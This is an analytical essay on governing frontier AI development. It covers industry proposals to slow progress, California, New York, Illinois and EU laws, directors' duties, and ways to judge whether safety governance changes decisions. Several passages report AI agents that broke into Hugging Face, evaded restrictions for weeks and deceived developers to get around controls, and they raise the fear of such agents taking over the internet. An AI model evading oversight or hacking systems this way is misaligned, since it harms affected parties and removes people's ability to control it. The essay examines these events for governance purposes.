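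Delaying a release may also hurt a company less than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have reacted to other news or expected the delay to be short. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, in November 2022, but Anthropic later held the largest initial public offering on record. This one case shows that a company can survive letting a competitor launch first, though it doesn't prove that delays generally do little harm.

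### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei would prefer the whole industry to slow down. In September, he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that they seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators.

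By November Amodei had turned this into an outline for legislation, with two ways to slow frontier AI development. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds until their safety had improved to match. He was more enthusiastic about blocking models because it would reward companies for developing better safeguards. He suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause was necessary.

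That is a good reason to prefer thresholds, but Anthropic rewrote its own policy partly because it could not tell whether models had passed them. A government agency would face the same uncertainty, and would also have to deal with companies that had billions of dollars at stake in the answer. A limit on computing power is cruder and treats careful and careless companies alike, but inspectors could check it more easily.

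Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year. The wait would slow progress proportionally more as AI sped up development. A 90-day wait adds 50% to the time for a generation that takes 180 days, and 300% if AI cuts that time to 30 days.

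Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. This would add only 8% to a 180-day generation, so for now it is more useful as a trial than as a way to slow development. A company could also avoid the longer wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly" more capable, unless regulators measured the total improvement since the last wait.

OpenAI's leaders have moved in a similar direction. In early September, Axios published Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days later, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted slowing down would have drawbacks, but thought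 maintaining confidence in American AI companies justified them. OpenAI's most concrete proposal is the safety documentation for training runs described earlier.

An agreement between companies could also break competition law, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted. Governments normally forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers usually lose out. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman has also described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to slow the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how.

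### Critics who want an earlier stop

Some critics think these proposals come too late and ask for too little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

Amodei defends Anthropic's position with what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic attracts recruits or customers by adopting a responsible practice, other companies copy it. He believes this works best for the leading company, though he admits that staying ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the standard that Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an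 example from second place. This objection is strong because it means Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If fast development has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic does it and a 60% chance when somebody else does, and others will carry on regardless, then Anthropic makes the outcome worse by stopping. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the two figures, and the leaders of every company can believe that they are the careful ones. If the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both believe this, both companies go ahead and at least one of them is wrong.

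Anthropic's finances make its judgement harder to trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October prospectus to mean that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The delays in November show that it was willing to slow down alone for at least a few weeks. But the company has told investors that its business depends on using AI to speed up its research, which Amodei wants the law to restrain.

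### The fear of losing the lead

Some people worry that any slowdown will benefit a worse actor. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, September 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development even as the two companies agreed on the need for caution. Amodei partly shares this worry. He calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

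Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the whole American industry waited six weeks and Chinese companies did not, it would lose about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. That is a significant loss, but a country could accept it once or twice. In September, Amodei discussed a longer delay. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, but even one year is as long as the whole lead.

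He wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Chip restrictions might widen the gap and allow a longer delay, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate. According to a Fudan University analysis, a pause would be viable only if both countries took part. The same analysis describes Anthropic's proposals as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position, so American companies may struggle to convince China that they aren't just trying to stay ahead.

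## What law and standards require of executives and directors

A company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals. A law that applies to every company in a market reduces this problem, but only if it would restrain a careless company. As of December 2026, most laws on frontier models require companies to publish a safety policy, follow it and report certain incidents, but let each company decide how safe its models have to be.

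If a law only requires a company to publish a safety policy and follow it, a company with a weak policy can still fully comply. Similarly, if a city only required restaurants to publish a hygiene plan and follow it, a restaurant could legally plan to clean its kitchen once a month. A rule that chilled food must stay below 5°C would set a level of safety. European law comes closest to setting one for AI.

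| Law | Who is covered | Main duties and their timing | Enforcement and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties need revenue above $500 million. | Publish a framework and follow it. Report on each model by the day of release. | Attorney General. $1 million per violation. |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, plus registration before developing, deploying or operating a model | Attorney General. $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation. |
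| EU AI Act | Companies offering models with systemic risk in the EU, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, sometimes during training. Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. | European Commission. 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Directors and officers of Delaware corporations | Keep a working system for reporting serious risks at all times | Shareholders, suing on the company's behalf. No fixed maximum. |

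### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to cover ten subjects in its framework, including capability thresholds, security for unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. The developer must also describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reason for it, within 30 days.

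The company does not have to file anything before a particular training run. The first public document about an individual model is a transparency report, due by the day of release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments took these assessments out of public view and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

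One rule gives directors information that management might otherwise keep to itself. A company must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers and breaches of the law. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The rule covers only warnings sent through this official channel, so it would not necessarily have helped the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring.

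The civil penalty also applies if a company breaks its own framework, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a penalty of that size alone is unlikely to change a decision about a training run. Executives may worry more about having to defend a broken safety promise in court.

California said that its first AI safety law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A reportable incident usually has to involve death, injury, or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had evaded restrictions for weeks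 without physically hurting anyone, and a state should want to hear about such incidents because they give early warning.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in choosing it over an earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

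There is still a good case for starting with disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own controls, lets the government check their claims, and produces evidence for later laws. They also think California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the state currently has to take much more on trust than it can verify.

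### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a revised one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law but gives companies less choice in how they comply. They must describe their practices "in detail" and report on internal use every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. The responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules.

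New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, while California allows 15 days after discovery. New York defines these incidents in the same way as California, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face there either.

From January, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement applies to training as well as release, but it is easy to meet because the statement mainly covers ownership and contact details. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the Attorney General had set up a team to enforce the law.

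New York lawmakers passed a bill in June 2025 that required developers to have safeguards that prevented an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final law does not include this requirement. The state senator who sponsored it has introduced another bill that would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

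Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models, and the company must publish a redacted report that identifies each failure to comply. Directors will then be able to learn from someone other than management whether the company kept its promises. But because the auditor checks compliance with the law, a company with a lax framework could still pass.

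Federal action could override all three state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would replace state rules but impose a duty of care on AI companies. Executives have to plan for the state laws until Congress replaces them.

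### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, so its duties can begin before training ends.

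Under the Act, the company must test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. It must achieve results as well as produce documents, although people can disagree about what is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the full code of practice, published in July 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

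Signatories agree to confirm their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, to run lighter tests at suitable points in development, and to give the Commission a report on the model before release. Most importantly, they agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can question them.

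The safety and security chapter is unusually specific about who does what. A board committee or another independent body should oversee systemic risk. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor them, and must not also run research or products. Internal auditors or their equivalent check the whole risk management system for the board, with outside help where appropriate.

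Leaders must also ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum, but a company that kept refusing its safety team's requests for chips, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Superalignment team, would struggle to show that it had complied. Under the code, leaders should also use incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking, protect staff who raise concerns, and remind all staff each year how to raise them.

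OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models there. That board could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but it seems less able to stop a training run in the United States if the parent company wanted to continue.

The Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules since 2 August 2026. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to affect a decision about a release. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories outside the EU may not be covered.

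### OpenAI's enforceable and voluntary frameworks

SB 53, a California law, makes companies liable for breaking their own frameworks, so executives need to know which of their promises it covers. At OpenAI, it covers the Frontier Governance Framework, while the older Preparedness Framework remains voluntary. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (enforceable in California) |
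|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI must halt at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. There is no express duty to halt. |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered in some cases, where a model might get round oversight |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
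| Harms | Only the very largest disasters | Smaller disasters too, and harmful manipulation |
| Changes | The chief executive or a delegate decides | OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publishes its reasons within 30 days |

The criticism is fair on the most important point, when OpenAI has to stop development. A prosecutor could argue that the newer framework lets OpenAI continue only when the risk is acceptable, but would have to infer that duty, which the older framework states outright. But the newer framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of harm. It also requires OpenAI to write down why it accepts a risk and what would make that reasoning fail.

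Any law that requires a company to publish and follow its own policy gives the company a reason to avoid firm promises, because it could be penalised for breaking them. Regulators can reduce this weakness by setting minimum contents for the policy, as the proposed New York bill would.

The law still bears on the Preparedness Framework, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it was following this older framework, the Attorney General could arguably act on that statement. OpenAI would have a defence if it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

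### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that the framework required these safeguards because OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity.

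OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It acknowledged the wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a High cybersecurity rating came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long periods. Based on indirect tests, OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Critics replied that the text was clear and the tests were weak evidence.

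The allegation remains unproven, and in September Not For Private Gain still described it as something that "some have claimed". Because the argument was about what OpenAI had promised, the Midas Project did not need to show that the model was dangerous. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent rule linking a cybersecurity rating to safeguards against misalignment, so a similar complaint would be harder to make today. Boards can avoid such disputes by having someone who did not write the framework check the wording before a model reaches the relevant threshold.

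### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors also have duties under company law, regardless of what the company has published about AI. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, which followed illegal payments at a healthcare company, a Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about serious problems reaches them.

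Later cases settled that directors break this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In 2023 a Delaware court confirmed, in a case about McDonald's, that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of work. A head of safety or a chief information security officer who learns of a grave problem may therefore have a legal duty to report it upward.

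These claims usually fail. The *Caremark* court called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and they need specific facts before they can question witnesses. Most large companies have some kind of reporting system, and judges do not infer bad faith just because it failed. Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for misjudging an ordinary business risk. In 2009, for example, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in its mortgage investments.

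In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries proceed because the board had apparently made no effort to oversee the safety of the company's ice cream. Three people died after eating products contaminated with listeria. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring management to report problems. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes did not show that they had told the directors. The court held that the company's compliance with routine food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring a risk on which the whole business depended.

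The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to pursue claims that the directors had failed to set up a system for overseeing aircraft safety and had ignored the first crash as a warning. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and management reported to the board on safety only when it chose to. The complaint also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and did not properly investigate whether the aircraft was safe.

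Both decisions came before any trial and addressed only whether the claims could go ahead. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company, not to the victims' families. The sum is far larger than any single penalty under SB 53. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience of aviation safety.

The safety of frontier models is probably as central to an AI company as food safety was to Blue Bell. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* argues that AI is becoming the kind of critical risk that the *Caremark* duty covers, even at companies that only use it. SB 53 may also make *Caremark* claims easier, because a company that breaks its own framework can now be breaking the law, and courts take a failure to oversee legal compliance more seriously than a bad business judgement.

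OpenAI has a safety committee, and Anthropic's board receives Risk Reports, so shareholders would struggle to argue that either company had no system at all. They might have a stronger case if they could show that directors received a serious warning and did nothing. What OpenAI's committee knew before July could therefore also matter legally. But the committee belongs to the nonprofit, while shareholders would be suing over the conduct of the commercial company's directors. A court might ask whether the commercial board had its own way of hearing about safety problems.

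A board can protect itself, and probably the public, by writing model safety into a committee's duties, discussing it at fixed intervals and requiring management to report serious incidents at once. It should also keep proper minutes, because since 2025 Delaware law has mostly let shareholders obtain only formal records, such as minutes and board papers, before they sue. A court deciding whether to let a claim proceed may therefore see little else.

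### Public benefit corporations

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors can delay a model if they think this serves shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom because they must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of people it materially affects. They can therefore accept lower profit for safety without having to claim that shareholders will eventually gain.

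The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest, so they could also decide that the benefits of a fast release outweigh the danger. A court will normally accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. People harmed by a model cannot sue over how directors weighed the interests. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company such as Anthropic, $2 million worth if that is less.

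Public benefit status thus protects cautious directors more than it restrains reckless ones. A company with this status must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it does not have to report to anyone else. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general go further by barring directors from considering financial interests in safety decisions. The agreements also require an annual public report, according to Not For Private Gain.

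### Companies that only use AI

Most companies will never train a frontier model, and their main guidance comes from voluntary standards. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, top management sets an AI policy that fits the company's strategy, assigns responsibilities, provides resources and reviews the management system at planned intervals. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published the same year by the US standards agency NIST, calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risks. It also covers risks from suppliers and ways to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. For example, a bank that buys a customer-service chatbot would make a named executive responsible for it, test it on questions from the bank's own customers, and keep staff ready to take over. In a 2025 survey cited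 by CLS Blue Sky Blog, only 27% of boards had formally added AI governance to their committees' charters. Both standards cover how a company manages risk but don't set a level of safety that its AI systems must reach.

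## Judging whether safety governance changes decisions

A company can satisfy most current laws and standards with a published policy, named officials and regular reports. It could have all of these and still train and release the same models it would have without them. Directors, regulators and investors who want to know whether safety governance works therefore have to look for decisions it changed.

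Outsiders find it hard to judge whether safety governance changes a company's decisions. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Directors can see much more, but they need to know what to look for.

### Six tests of real influence

| Question | Evidence of influence | Evidence of little influence |
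|---|---|---|
| Has anyone delayed or refused a step against the company's commercial interest? | Records of the planned date, the objection and what the delay cost | Every delay also suited the business |
| Did the company set limits before the capability appeared? | Dated thresholds and safeguards, older than the first worrying test result | The company wrote its limits while a finished model waited for approval |
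| Did money and staff follow? | Safety teams received the promised chips and people, even when product teams wanted them | Managers routinely turned down safety teams' requests |
| Did the decision-maker see contrary evidence? | A dissenting report among the papers for the decision, with a reply | Objections stopped lower down or arrived after the decision |
| Did the limits hold when they began to bind? | A model reached a limit and the company accepted the consequences | The company loosened the limit as a model approached it |
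| Can outsiders check? | Evaluators choose what to examine and publish without permission | The company publishes only its own summary |

Evidence counts for more if a company with weak governance would struggle to produce it. Suppose an assessor initially thinks that a company's governance is as likely to be effective as not. The assessor can then update that view as follows:

**Confidence after seeing the evidence = share of effective companies that have it ÷ (share of effective companies + share of ineffective companies that have it)**

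Refusing a profitable release on safety grounds is harder to fake than publishing a safety framework, so it is better evidence that a company's safety governance is effective. An assessor might start out 50% confident that the governance is effective. If 95% of companies with effective governance publish a framework, but 80% of the others do too, a framework raises that confidence only to 54%. If 40% of companies with effective governance have refused such a release, and only 5% of the others have, a refusal raises it to 89%. These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones.

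A loosened limit is harder to interpret, because companies also revise limits when they learn the old ones were wrong. An assessor can ask whether a model was close to the limit at the time, whether the company explained the change, and whether the looser limit applied to that model.

### Zico Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has affected releases is testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that the board committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

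Kolter's testimony is more useful than a policy document because he was describing decisions rather than written powers. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones. They suggest that the committee reads the evidence closely enough to notice gaps, and that some releases wait until it has finished.

But *Not For Private Gain* could not establish when or why the committee asked for the two delays. The public also doesn't know which models the delays affected, how long they lasted, or whether management had already decided it needed more time. The committee might have waited three days for a late test result or held back a finished model for two months, and Kolter could have described either as a delay.

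The reasons for the delays matter because the committee deals with more than catastrophic risk. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article's examples of what the committee could stop ranged from a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that damages users' mental health. Both delays could have been about ordinary product safety. If so, they would still be worthwhile, but they would give little evidence of whether the committee could hold back a model with dangerous capabilities.

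Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the commercial company, was also asked in testimony whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the commercial company "ensures safety". He was answering a narrow question about research, so this is weak evidence of how he sees the committee. Still, a chair who thinks of safety as the company's job may be slow to give the committee its own staff.

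OpenAI could clear up most of this without revealing anything sensitive. For each delay, it could publish the model's name, the planned and actual release dates, the date of the committee's request and a general reason for the delay. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the committee used its powers.

### Scoring what companies promise

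Since outsiders rarely see decisions, researchers have mostly assessed documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the practice, 50% if it describes the practice reasonably well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

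Governance is one of the criteria's four equally weighted areas. It covers who is responsible for each risk, who makes decisions, who can challenge management, whether auditors check the work, and what the board oversees. It also covers what the company tells the public and its attitude to risk, including how it treats staff who speak up.

Anthropic scored highest on governance, with 49%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% and OpenAI 35%, while the median was 20%. The overall scores across all four areas were 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI, so Anthropic's narrow lead depended heavily on governance.

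Anthropic scored 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, while the median company scored zero for this kind of executive. Anthropic also scored 90% for encouraging staff to speak up. OpenAI scored 90% each for its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee, but zero for internal audit. These scores fit the companies' written arrangements, in which Anthropic gives more power to one official and OpenAI relies more on committees.

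A company that copied the best provision from every framework would score 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues think the gap between the median and the best provisions may be largely a problem of adoption, because banks and other industries have long used risk officers, board committees and auditors. The equivalent score for analysing and evaluating risk was only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

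G42's second place deserves some caution. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they did this work, had helped write G42's framework. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. A company that is years away from building a dangerous capability can promise to stop there without giving up much.

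### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each heading.

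Anthropic ranked first in the index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One passage in the index lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ instead. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and such small differences shouldn't be given much weight.

For five companies, the governance results can be compared with the scores for frameworks:

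| Company | Governance score from Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- |

Both rankings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank the other three companies in opposite orders, probably because they define "governance" differently. Three of the institute's four governance headings are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about the company's legal structure and mandate. None directly covers whether anyone has stopped a model.

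The index catches some differences between companies' policies and their behaviour. For instance, the experts thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company. They also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records on whistleblowing did not match their policies.

The overall grade mixes safety practice with policy views, since one heading covers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The grades are also slightly out of date, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident.

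### Why good documents are weak evidence of good conduct

A framework's score can be too high if the company doesn't do what it promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a public document about a model and its tests.

The score can also be too low. A scorer who read only Anthropic's policy would have marked the company down for dropping its promise to pause, and would have missed that it voluntarily delayed its next training run.

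OpenAI's answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute show how much a document can leave out. A year after publishing its current Preparedness Framework, the company still described implementation as "in progress". It also said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. The tests could still have influenced the public release, but they came too late to inform the decision to give many staff access. OpenAI deserves credit for answering, since four of the nine companies did not return the survey.

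Assessors can learn more from a company's safety documents by comparing versions over time. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework when the model was released in July 2025. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI gave outsiders no clear justification for removing them just after a model had exceeded them, though the draft was not a binding promise and the company may have had good reasons for the change.

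Google DeepMind also made its framework less specific. The older version set the threshold for automated AI research at a substantial acceleration, such as double the rate between 2020 and 2024. The newer version refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. The older version also named three internal councils that could be involved in decisions, while the newer one mentions only an "appropriate governance function". In the 2026 index, the experts found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

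The company's practice may not have changed, but vaguer documents make it harder to show later that a company broke its word. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

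### Risk managers at American banks

Comparing outcomes at companies with strong risk management to outcomes at those with weak risk management would give better evidence. There are too few frontier AI companies to do this well, so the closest evidence comes from banking.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied American bank holding companies, which own one or more banks, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. In the 2010 version, they used public filings to find out how 74 of the largest listed companies organised risk management, then built an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were.

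The index measured whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. Pay served as a sign of status, since a chief executive may find it easier to ignore a risk officer who earns a tenth as much. The index also measured whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with finance experience, and whether the committee met more often than was typical. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the measures with principal component analysis, which weights them to capture as much of their shared variation as possible.

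In 2007 and 2008, companies that had a high score in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at its centre, had a smaller share of bad loans, and exposed their shareholders to less severe losses. The final version of the paper, published in 2013, extended the analysis to cover 1995 to 2010. Companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next, meaning that their shares fell less on the worst trading days.

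These results are encouraging because the researchers measured outcomes as well as structure. However, the results don't prove that powerful risk officers caused the lower losses. Cautious directors might appoint a strong risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well even without the officer. The researchers tried to allow for this by following the same banks over time, which removes the effect of any trait that never changes, but not the effect of a new chief executive who makes the bank more cautious in several ways at once.

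Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks performed better in the same crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. The same doubt about cause applies, but the finding gives some support to having a safety officer report directly to the board, which Anthropic's policy does not require.

AI companies differ from banks in ways that make the comparison less reliable. Banks have long records of bad loans and market losses, so a risk officer can often support a warning with data. A bank's shareholders also bear much of the loss when it takes too much risk. If a frontier model caused a disaster, most of the victims would probably have no connection with the company, so its executives would have less financial reason to listen to the safety officer. An AI company may therefore need to give its safety officer stronger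 formal powers than a bank gives its risk officer.

### The safety organisation behind the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam.

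NASA had safety staff, procedures and regular reviews, but the investigators found that the safety staff lacked independence. The staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and the safety office at headquarters had no direct authority over them. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, an earlier commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it all of that authority.

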